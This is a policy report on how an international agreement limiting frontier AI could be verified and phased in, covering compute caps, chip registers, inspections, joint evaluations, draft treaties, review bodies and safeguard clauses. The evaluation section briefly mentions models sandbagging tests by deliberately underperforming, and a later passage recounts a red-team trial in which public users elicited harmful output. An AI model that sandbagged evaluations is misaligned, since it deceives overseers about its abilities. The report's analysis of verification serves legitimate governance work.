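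Two competent inspectors with the same complete logs should reach nearly the same compute total. They may disagree about what to include, but the parties can settle that in advance. A test score is harder to agree on because it describes how a model performed in one particular test.

The test set-up alone can change a model's score. Suppose a model scores 95% on a reasoning test with tools adapted to it, but 70% with standard tools. If an agreement required extra safeguards for every model that scored above 90%, the choice of tools would decide whether the rule applied to this one.

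The result also depends on how hard testers work to get a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. They might improve the instructions, for instance, or give the model better tools. A high score on a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A state under an agreement would usually want its models to score low, so it would have little reason to try, whereas an importer checking a tariff has good reason to look for violations.

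The model may also behave differently when tested. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the open problems in evaluation. If a model can recognise a test and hold back, or its developer has trained it to, testers may not find the hidden ability even with more effort.

Testers also have to know that they have the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside a protected area of a chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run. The same technology could show that the tested model is the one the developer later releases. They doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state, and note that solving this problem would not fix the weaknesses of the tests themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that even if everyone accepts a score, someone still has to show that staying below it makes the world safer. The same applies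 to a compute threshold.

### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments have begun working to make scores comparable. In 2024 they set up a network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

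The network ran its first three joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The July test examined AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with tools. The department reports that the UK, Singapore and Japan led it, and that it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

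These exercises were meant to improve the methods. In December 2025, members and companies met in San Diego and reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network presented its first best-practice guidance for outside testers, which covers how to keep test conditions and scoring comparable, how to improve elicitation step by step, and what records to keep.

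Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or prepare it for a test. A treaty would face the same conflict. A party can't fully check a test without seeing the questions, but a developer who sees them in advance can train the model on them.

The network's experience is encouraging but limited. Its exercises show that governments on fairly good terms can agree on how to test a model, but China is not a member, and none of the institutes had to decide whether another member was breaking a promise.

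### Which duties could others observe?

The duties below are ordered by how easily outsiders could notice a breach, starting with the easiest. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, because states have not yet taken on most of these duties in an international agreement. A duty near the top may still do little to reduce risk.

| Rank | Duty | Who could notice a breach | Main difficulty |
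|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a law that requires reports on large training runs | Anyone who can read the law | A published law may go unenforced |
| 2 | Declare data centres above about 10 megawatts | Other states, by satellite | Deliberate concealment |
| 3 | Register newly made advanced chips | The few companies that make them and their parts | Resale and smuggling after the first sale |
| 4 | Submit new models for testing before public release | Testing institutes, and users who see an untested model on sale | Proving that the tested and released models are the same |
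| 5 | Keep registered chips at declared sites | Inspectors and the operators of location servers | Staged inspections and stolen keys |
| 6 | Do no undeclared training at declared sites | Inspectors with power meters or probes | Disguised training |
| 7 | Report the compute used in each declared run accurately | Verifiers who can re-run parts of it | No computers that both sides trust |
| 8 | Keep no hidden clusters of chips | Utilities, staff and intelligence agencies | Small sites, and a grid under the suspect's control |
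| 9 | Keep every training run in the country below a cap | Verifiers, if they can check both declared and hidden sites | One undetected site is enough for a breach |
| 10 | Keep models below a stated level of dangerous ability | Testers, in part | A low score is weak evidence |
| 11 | Use a set share of national compute for safety research | Hardly anyone outside the country | Agreeing on what counts as safety research |

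## How could duties on compute and model evaluation be phased in?

The duties that outsiders can check most easily, such as declaring large data centres, are mostly also the ones a state gains least by breaking. An agreement could begin with those and add caps and shared tests later. The stages in China's accession protocol mainly gave its industries and regulators time to adjust. Economists have also studied how stages between rivals limit what each side can lose while it finds out whether the other keeps its word.

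### Why wary partners start small

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long-term partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners set the stakes together, then each decides alone whether to cooperate or betray. In the equilibrium Watson studied, they start with small stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that trustworthy partners can reach cooperation this way no matter how pessimistic they are at first.

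Models of trade give a second reason. Average tariffs in rich countries fell from about 50% after the Second World War to about 5%, but only over a long series of negotiating rounds. *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments* (Lockwood and Zissimos, 2002) attributes the slow pace to weak penalties. A country can break a promise for a while before others notice, and WTO rules then let those others withdraw only concessions of equal value. Countries keep each tariff cut because breaking it would lose them the cuts promised for later.

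A difference in size between countries can also be a reason to phase in an agreement. Bond and Park (2002), in *Gradualism in Trade Agreements with Asymmetric Countries*, found that if only one of two unequal countries is tempted to cheat, the most efficient agreement starts with some protection and reaches free trade later.

The trade models fit AI imperfectly. Lockwood and Zissimos get gradual tariff cuts only when they limit both cheating and punishment. In their model, the worst a country does is fail to make the next cut, because raising a tariff would lose it too much goodwill. A state that secretly trains an AI model faces no such limit on its cheating.

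Opening to trade also tends to make cheating less attractive over time. In one of the models that Lockwood and Zissimos review, workers who leave a protected industry lose the skills they used there, so bringing protection back is worth less. A limit on AI training has no similar effect, and if chips keep accumulating while the limit is in force, breaking it becomes increasingly attractive.

### One month or ten months

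A party will keep to a stage if what it could gain by cheating, up to the moment when the others respond, is smaller than the cooperation it would then lose:

g × L < V

Here g is the gain from each month of cheating, L is the lag in months before the others detect the breach and respond, and V is the value of the cooperation that would end, including the later stages.

As an invented example, suppose a state gains 2 units a month from cooperation and a breach would lose it the next 12 months of that gain, so V, the value it would lose, is 24 units. Hiding chips from a declaration gains the state 1 unit a month, and secretly training models above a cap gains it 6.

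| Stage | Gain with a one-month lag | Gain with a ten-month lag | Does it hold against a V of 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declaration | 1 | 10 | Yes, with either lag |
| Cap on training | 6 | 60 | Only with the one-month lag |

The cap holds only if the lag is under four months. With a ten-month lag, the parties would have to loosen the cap until a party would gain less than 2.4 a month by breaking it, or raise the value of continued cooperation above 60.

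Both lags are plausible, but for different places. At declared sites, the power-meter method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated caught most hidden training runs within a day. With the best disguise they found, about one run in seven still went undetected after a day. A one-month lag would give officials time to check an alarm and agree on a response.

Detection at undeclared sites may take longer than ten months, even though Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site with 100,000 chips difficult to conceal. A party that wanted to cheat would do so where detection takes longest, so the parties should plan for the longer delay.

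The inequality also assumes that the injured side can still take something away, but a state that had overtaken its rival might not care about the loss. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) therefore also requires that the injured side detect the breach and respond before the violator catches up with it.

In Gan's example, a leader and a follower six months behind both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. Before the pause, 81% of the follower's progress came from picking up the leader's advances. It gains less this way as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But the example assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating a year in needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A response that takes ten months would be in time if the cheating began at the start of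 the pause, but too late if it began a year in. A one-month response would be in time in all three cases.

Unlike my inequality, Gan's model also treats detection as a matter of chance. Given the payoffs Gan assumed, a 32% chance of discovery within the 12 months is enough to deter the follower at the start of the pause. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so this chance of discovery offers little protection against a government that misjudges its own interests.

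These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. In the same example, after the pause ends, the leader is still the first to reach the final level of capability. Being overtaken temporarily matters only if a short lead is valuable in itself, for instance in a military crisis.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is the author's illustration, not a published proposal. It assumes that one state leads and another is some months behind, and it counts months from the day the agreement takes effect.

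| Stage and latest start | Duty on both states | What the other side checks | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze on listed activities, day 1 | Open no AI data centre above 10 megawatts without notice; move no chips without a record; keep all sales and power records | Satellite images and chip makers' shipment records | Chips that the coming count may miss |
| 2. Declaration of chips, month 3 | List every cluster and its location, largest first | Declared totals against shipment records; location checks | Chips for a later secret run, hidden behind a false declaration |
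| 3. Trial inspections, month 4 | Admit inspectors to a few sites that the other side picks | Whether the chips are there and running; how well the meters work | Hardly any computing power, but knowledge of the rival's sites and the inspectors' methods |
| 4. Compute threshold, month 9 | Report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and stay below an agreed cap | Power readings at declared sites; searches elsewhere | For the leader, a longer lead; for the follower, a chance to overtake |
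| 5. Shared evaluations, month 12 | Submit models above the threshold to a joint test before release | Whether the tested and released models are the same | An earlier release, or advance sight of the test questions |

The freeze serves the same purpose as the standstill rule in China's protocol, and like that rule, it covers only the items on the list. A state that expects its chips to be counted in three months has a reason to hide them now, so the parties need a baseline from the first day.

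The trial inspections would measure L, the time inspectors take to find a violation. The host could run a disguised training job on a date disclosed only to a neutral referee, and both sides would see how long the inspectors took to find it. A failed trial would be embarrassing but do little harm, and the parties could fix the method before anything important depended on it.

Stages 1 and 2 look small, but some of the gains from cheating in them come later. Chips hidden in month 2 are of little use until the cap applies, when they can be used to break it. A patient cheat could therefore behave well during the trials and still be ready to cheat in stage 4. This is the main weakness of starting small in AI, so the cap shouldn't begin just because the earlier stages went smoothly.

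A better test is how many chips inspectors can't account for. At the speed Parshall assumes for an H100, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 48,000 chips for one month, or 4,800 for ten. If inspectors need ten months to find a hidden site, a state can safely leave only a few thousand of its rival's chips unaccounted for. The estimate of about a million missing chips worldwide suggests that a cap at this level could not start soon.

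Shared evaluations come last because a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and because testing exposes the most secrets. The two states could practice them earlier on older models, much as the international network of AI institutes has already done without a binding limit.

A single threshold also affects the two states differently. The leader trains the larger models, so it would reach a cap first and give up more at the start, while the follower might lose nothing for months.

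### Two published drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, moves much faster than the schedule above and sets far lower limits:

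- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, each state must register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. It must update the register every 90 days.
- A technical body tests models trained within the limits, to see whether the limits need to change.

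The ban's threshold would be set below the size of the largest models of the time. By the draft's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues justify this caution by arguing that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They also cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required its parties to scrap dozens of existing warships.

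They considered staging the count, with states declaring data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. This would suit the intelligence services, which find large sites first. But they say it leaves more time to hide chips, a weakness it shares with stages 1 and 2 above. Their 120 days and my three months are both guesses at how to balance the two problems. The largest-first order seems worth keeping, as long as the freeze covers the small sites from the first day.

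An appendix to the draft also describes a slower, hypothetical path with six stages and no dates. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential yearly disclosures and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test the checks, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The fifth stage would cover research on making superintelligence safe, and the sixth its development.

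Under MIRI's sequence, most of the learning that Watson describes would happen before any state was bound, and the stakes would then rise steeply within 120 days. Under China's protocol, by contrast, most of the testing came after entry. MIRI's sequence makes sense if the states can't trust each other with partial limits, but it gives them little practice with binding limits.

The second draft, a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), has no dated stages. National AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure the developer paused. Outside auditors would also examine the developer's security and risk management.

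This treaty ties the limit directly to the danger, which a compute cap does only roughly. But the limit then depends on evaluations, the weakest kind of evidence. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They would therefore let institutes also demand a safety case, in which the developer has to argue from several kinds of evidence that the risk stays below a stated level.

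They also leave the threshold for the institutes to set and revise. The proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP would have the advantage of following a 2023 US executive order that used the same figure. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would consider a ban at that threshold too late.

### Does the calendar fit?

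China had three years to open its trading rights and more than eight to finish its tariff cuts. Unlike a 10% tariff ceiling, a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had required 2.7 × 10^27. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 4 × 10^24.

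Training runs are also short. Parshall uses a formula to estimate the longest run worth starting, based on how fast chips and methods improve and spending grows, since a later run on better equipment overtakes one that lasts too long. At current rates, that limit is about 4.5 months, so a state that broke a cap could finish its run and start using the model well before a ten-month search had found the site. If an agreement slowed these trends, the same formula would give about two years. Inspectors would then have much more time, so the cap would be easier to police than when it first took effect.

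The parties would have to change limits within months but might need five years or more to build the checks to verify them. A schedule copied from China's accession would be too slow for the limits, while one as fast as MIRI's would rely on inspectors and records, because little else would be ready.

The parties can partly separate the two. Both drafts let a technical body change the threshold without reopening the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the head of that body can change it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Under the conditional treaty, the safety institutes would revise the threshold, and the proposals that treaty draws on range from a yearly review to one every couple of months.

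The parties could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. MIRI's draft gives its governing council this power so that no state can build up enough chips to break out of the agreement quickly.

Gan's result implies that checks should become stricter as a pause goes on. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter the follower roughly doubles over the first 24 months. China's transitional review, by contrast, became less frequent at the end. That made some sense for trade, since China had by then carried out most of its staged duties.

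Slow responses also shorten the pause that the two states can sustain. In Gan's main case, they can sustain cooperation until about month 19, after which monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth to them. A one-month delay in responding moves that date up to about month 15, and a two-month delay moves it up to month 11. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it back to about month 32.

Even so, a five-year pause looks long by this standard. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart five years later. The six years before the pause would allow time for trials, but for the pause to last, monitoring would have to be cheap and compute would have to grow more slowly.

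Governments are still near the start of this process. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Chinese and US leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which is a step towards the first of MIRI's six stages.

### Fixed dates or events?

A stage can begin on a set date or when a specified event happens. Dates are easy to verify, and neither side has to agree that the other is ready. China's safeguard and textile clauses ended when their texts said they would. But a date can arrive before the checks work, or long after the technology has made the stage pointless, and the parties can still dispute what it means, as WTO members did with Section 15 of China's accession protocol.

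An event that triggers the next stage can track what matters, such as the number of missing chips falling below 5,000, but someone has to decide whether it has happened. A state that dislikes the next stage can delay it by letting its inspections go badly. China's market-economy status had the reverse problem, because the importing countries decided whether China qualified.

The better choice depends on whether a stage tightens or loosens the rules. If it tightens them, the reluctant party gains from delay, so a condition should come with a latest date. If it loosens them, an impatient party has a reason to declare success early, so both sides should have to confirm that the condition has been met.

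This rule works poorly for stage 4. If inspectors still can't account for tens of thousands of chips by month 9, starting the cap anyway would reward whoever hid them. The latest date could instead trigger more inspections and a lower reporting threshold while the cap is on hold. This gives a state that opposes the cap some power to delay it, but that state would face more intrusive inspections.

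### How a limit ends

How to start a limit has received far more attention than how to end one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight arrangements, including the START nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None sets criteria for deciding when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early.

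Finke assumes a cap on training compute that the parties raise in steps, and looks for a condition that must be met before each increase. In Finke's order of priority, the condition should track the real level of risk, leave states enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have a precedent. Finke finds that every option falls short on at least one of these aims.

| Option | Finke's main objections |
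|---|---|
| No condition for ending | The limit may continue after the risk has gone, and states give up a clear way out |
| Fixed time limit | Developers can prepare to speed up on the day it ends, and lobbyists know when to press for or against renewal |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Others may not accept that the reason is valid, as with North Korea's exit from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |
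| No serious AI incidents | Someone could cause incidents to keep the limit, and a good record under a limit says little about safety without it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | Nobody has agreed on how to measure it, and states may disagree with the experts who judge it |
| A single global AI project | It needs unusual cooperation, and any state whose membership is required could block the end |
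| Let a later body set the conditions | Its accuracy and ease of verification depend on conditions that nobody has written yet |

Finke rates progress in preparedness as the most accurate option, but its problems show why nobody has written a good condition. A condition could require that testers fail to make an advanced model produce harmful output. In a trial Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a protected system, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the paid testers' results would have loosened the limit too early.

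Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed themselves to research before they could agree on binding cuts. Finke reverses the order by setting the limit first and the conditions for lifting it later.

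Postponing the question seems reasonable, since the alternatives require governments to write a test now that researchers can't yet define. But deterrence weakens as the limit's end approaches, because V in the inequality shrinks. In the invented example, a state with three months of cooperation left would lose only 6 units by cheating, the same amount it would gain from a single month above the cap, so even a one-month lag would no longer deter it. The prospect of an extension helps only if both sides expect it, and a state that wanted the limit to end could refuse.

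The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on the conditions well before the fifth year, while each still has something to lose. They would also need to state whether duties such as chip registers and inspections continue after the training cap ends, since an unclear text could lead to another dispute like the one over Section 15.

Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The clause is meant for a situation where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the limit and starts building. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider caught up. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

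Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. They are concerned about a state that leaves, while Finke is concerned about one that never joined. An agreement could use both periods, with four months if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building and 12 months in every other case.

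## What would a review body and a safeguard clause need in an AI agreement?

Withdrawal is a drastic response to a breach. A state that finds a few thousand undeclared chips in a rival's territory, or gets no reply to its questions, needs a body to hear its complaint and a limited way to protect itself while the agreement continues. China's protocol provided the transitional review for complaints and the special safeguard for protection, and better drafting could have fixed some of the faults in both. The clauses below are inferences from that record and from the rules of the nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectorates. No government has proposed them for AI.

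### Five repairs to the review

| Defect in the transitional review | Clause for an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Papers arrived days before the meetings, and lateness cost China nothing | Each party files its declaration 60 days before the yearly review. If it files late, the staff write their report from other evidence and record the delay. |
| China answered mostly orally and denied that it owed members written replies | Any party may send written questions. The other party answers in writing within 10 days. |
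| Committees could only list documents and attach minutes | A standing technical staff writes the report and draws conclusions. The reviewed party may attach a reply but may not edit the text. |
| China could block any criticism | The governing council adopts the report unless every member objects. |
| Other members could use China's answers in litigation | No party may cite another party's answers as an admission in a dispute. It may cite what inspectors measured. |

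A review body needs a standard for judging written answers. In 2004 the European Communities complained that some of China's answers were insufficient. China's representative asked for a definition of "sufficiency" so that he could prepare sufficient responses, according to the WTO's record of the Goods Council's review.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* has a workable clarification procedure. A state that receives a request for clarification must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the doubt, and explain how the information resolves it. The requesting state decides whether the reply is good enough. A suspicious government might never accept an answer, but its next step is to ask for a factual report by a group of experts, so its dissatisfaction can't lead directly to a penalty.

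The technical staff would matter most to states with small governments. GAO reported that four US agencies increased the staff of their key China-compliance offices from about 28 to 53 between 2000 and 2002 and still had trouble getting prompt, accurate translations of Chinese laws. The transitional review gave nobody at the WTO the job of assessing China, so members without such offices had to rely on members that had them. The gap between states would probably be wider in AI, because a reviewer needs people who can interpret training logs and power readings.

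The clause on litigation treats what a state admits differently from what inspectors find. A state that admits to miscounting its chips would not face a case based on that admission, but an inspection that confirmed the miscount could still support one. Otherwise a state could protect itself from any complaint by confessing first.

### What states have accepted elsewhere

The main nuclear and chemical inspectorates can reach a finding over the accused state's opposition, even though they don't use the WTO's rule that a report stands unless every member objects. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "shall report any non-compliance" to its director general, who must pass the report to a 35-member board. If the board finds a breach, it must tell the UN Security Council.

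On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Iran's mission complained that the board had acted "nonconsensually" (The Express Tribune, 2026). Under the transitional review's consensus rule, any one of the three opponents could have blocked the report.

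The chemical convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The council has 41 members, according to the *Executive Council* page of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. If both disputing states sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it.

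The 2015 Iran nuclear deal came closest to the WTO's rule. Any participant could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would then return unless the council voted to continue the relief. France, Germany and the UK gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

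The sanctions returned that month. The drafters had designed the procedure to prevent a veto, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. Russia called using it unlawful, so the dispute continued even though the automatic rule had decided the outcome.

None of these rules transfers easily to an agreement between two states. The commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty had only American and Russian members and decided by consensus, so either side could block a decision. With only two parties, reverse consensus would let either one push through any report it liked, and the accused state's only protection would be the independence of the staff. A council with neutral members and the chemical convention's voting rule would be safer.

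### Access on paper and in practice

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for less formal missions in Syria, the UK and elsewhere. One possible reason is that requesting a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, which embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing.

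The same document shows how an inspection right can weaken when nobody uses it. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other points where inspectors could enter. Members must also tell the OPCW which radio frequencies an inspection team may use, and 107 had not done so. An AI agreement should require these arrangements before it takes effect, along with a list of inspectors whom each party has agreed to admit.

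The review body's staff should also be able to start inspections themselves. The OPCW's staff can't ask to enter a suspect site unless a member state requests it, as FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that favours tough policies towards Russia and Iran, points out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban the development of superintelligence and create an agency to enforce the ban. The agency's analysts could propose inspections, but a majority of a 15-member council would have to approve each one. The host would then have 24 hours to grant access.

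That draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. That may be enough for sites that intelligence services have already found, but it's far too few for a search. Parshall's method of looking for hidden clusters needs about 2,700 visits a year in the United States alone. Random visits should therefore be a routine duty with no such limit, so that an inspector's arrival would imply no accusation.

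An inspectorate can report a state but can't force it to grant access. Iran has kept the IAEA out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Western governments were still pressing for access on 19 November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). The board's vote and the return of sanctions both worked as their drafters intended, but neither has led to an inspection.

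FDD (2026) quotes IAEA director general Rafael Grossi as saying that the agency lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's declared material more than a year ago. A gap like this would be worse in AI, because returning inspectors could count the chips again but might never learn what the chips had computed. At the speed Parshall assumes, a site with 100,000 H100 chips can perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, twice the threshold in the illustrative schedule. While inspectors are shut out, the agreement could treat the site as training at full capacity and count that much computation against its owner.

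### Strong review, weak review or none

An obvious objection is that governments won't accept a review with this much power. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. Members of existing bodies also resist stronger review. When the IAEA described in 2013 how it planned inspections around a state as a whole, it got a "decidedly vitriolic response", according to Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Some members used the occasion to question measures already in place.

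Still, 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for challenge inspections. They may have joined partly because they expected no state to request one, and so far none has.

The usual objection to a weak review body is that it gives false comfort. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, and by 2016 people thought the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified its elimination. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, later investigations showed that Syria had not complied and had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The OPCW had trained inspectors and real powers, so a weaker body could be fooled more easily.

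The more the parties give up in reliance on a review, the stronger it must be. If they only exchange reports of large training runs, a weak review does little harm and may teach them how to run a better one. If they have stopped training above a cap, each side relies on the review to protect it from being overtaken, and a review that can't find a breach may be worse than none. A cap should therefore wait until the stronger clauses are in force. Each review report should also state what the staff could not check, such as the number of chips they couldn't locate, so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence of a breach for proof of compliance.

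### Reviewing one state or all of them

Chinese officials resented a review that applied only to China, and told GAO that it had been "imposed on them". But one-sided inspection can last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, but does not require this of the nuclear powers. By 2022 there had been six cases of non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

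A review of a compute cap has to cover every party that could break the cap, because each gives up training in return for evidence about the others. Reviewing everyone costs more and exposes more secrets, but it also gives each party a reason to keep the procedure fair, since all of them will be reviewed.

An AI agreement could set how often each party is reviewed based on its share of declared compute, much as the WTO's ordinary Trade Policy Review examines the largest traders most often. The rule would not name any country, and states with few chips would rarely be inspected.

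### An outline of the safeguard

The special safeguard required showing that Chinese imports had caused an injury, and American officials disagreed about this in the tyre case. Charnovitz and Hoekman (2013) note in *US–Tyres* that GATT and WTO judges had previously upheld only one challenged safeguard, in 1951. An AI safeguard would do better with countable triggers. The numbers below are illustrative.

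1. **Trigger.** A party may act on evidence of an unregistered cluster of more than 1,000 H100s, a rise in declared compute well above what the other party forecast, a model that scores above an agreed danger level in a joint test, or a refusal to admit inspectors.
2. **Consultation.** The other party acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and answers in writing within five days.
3. **Response.** The complaining party may hold back chip sales, up to the number of chips in dispute. It may exceed its own cap only after the staff confirm that the other party has broken the cap, and only up to the size of the offending run.
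4. **Expiry.** The measure ends after 90 days. The party may renew it once if the staff certify that the problem continues.
5. **Price of misuse.** A party that was wrong pays for the inspection and the delay. If it used false evidence, it also loses the right to act before a staff finding for a year.

The 36 hours and five days come from the If Anyone Builds It draft. Section 16 of China's protocol allowed 60 days, which would be far too slow for AI.

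A safeguard trigger based on growth in declared compute needs to be set carefully. If a party's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by about 41% a quarter, so a trigger set at 25% quarterly growth would go off every quarter. Comparing declared compute with the party's own forecast avoids this, though it also encourages parties to forecast high. A rise in declared compute breaks no rule, so it should justify pausing chip sales but never suspending a cap.

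Test scores are better suited to triggering a safeguard clause than to proving compliance, because a high score is stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than a low score is that it lacks one. The response should fit the problem, so other parties could bar a high-scoring model from their markets until its developer adds protections.

A pause by one supplier would achieve little if others filled the gap, as with the tyre tariffs. Few countries make advanced chips, so an agreement that included all of them could prevent this. A party that sells no chips would need something else to withhold, such as the raw materials for making them.

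The If Anyone Builds It draft goes much further. As a last resort, it would let a state sabotage or bomb another's AI hardware, and would require other parties not to treat this as provocation. It's hard to imagine a government complying just after being bombed. But the draft also requires the acting state to publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, and that duty would suit a milder measure too.

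### From trigger to expiry

Suppose that states A and B both cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and that A sells B 6,000 advanced chips a month.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A's satellites find a 20-megawatt data centre missing from B's register, large enough for about 20,000 H100s. A sends the images to B and the staff, stops its chip shipments, and publishes its reason and the condition for resuming them. |
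| 2 | B acknowledges the complaint. The staff confirm that the images meet the trigger. If they had not, A would have had to resume sales. |
| 5 | B answers that a cloud company built the site and failed to register it. |
| 6 | Inspectors enter, count 20,000 chips, copy the power records and install meters. |
| 20 | The staff report that B broke its duty to register. The site had run for 30 days and could have performed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. |
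| 30 | The council adopts the report. B registers the site and agrees that the 4 × 10^25 counts towards its next training run, which leaves 6 × 10^25 under the cap. |
| 60 | The meters have shown nothing suspicious since B registered the site. The measure ends, and A delivers the 12,000 chips it held back. |

If B had refused to register the site, A could have renewed the measure on day 90. By day 100, A would have held back 20,000 chips, as many as the site contained, and reached the limit. A would then have had to resume sales or take the dispute to the council, which could have imposed further penalties.

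If the site had been a weather-forecasting centre with no AI chips, and A had resumed sales on day 20, A would have delayed 4,000 chips by an average of 10 days, or 960,000 chip-hours. At an invented rental price of $2 per chip-hour, A would owe B about $1.9 million.

That sum is too small to deter a large government from using the safeguard to harass a rival. But as with any escape clause, too harsh a penalty would stop parties from acting on a real alarm. The outline therefore adds the year without provisional action only for false evidence, not for honest mistakes.

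### Damage that nobody can undo

When a government wrongly blocks imports, it can lift the barrier and compensate the exporter with better access for other goods. A finished AI model is harder to undo. Inspectors could watch a developer delete it, but they could hardly prove that no copy exists, and the engineers would still know how they built it. No government can recall a model's weights once someone has published them. These points are inferences, since no state has yet tested a remedy for a breach of this kind.

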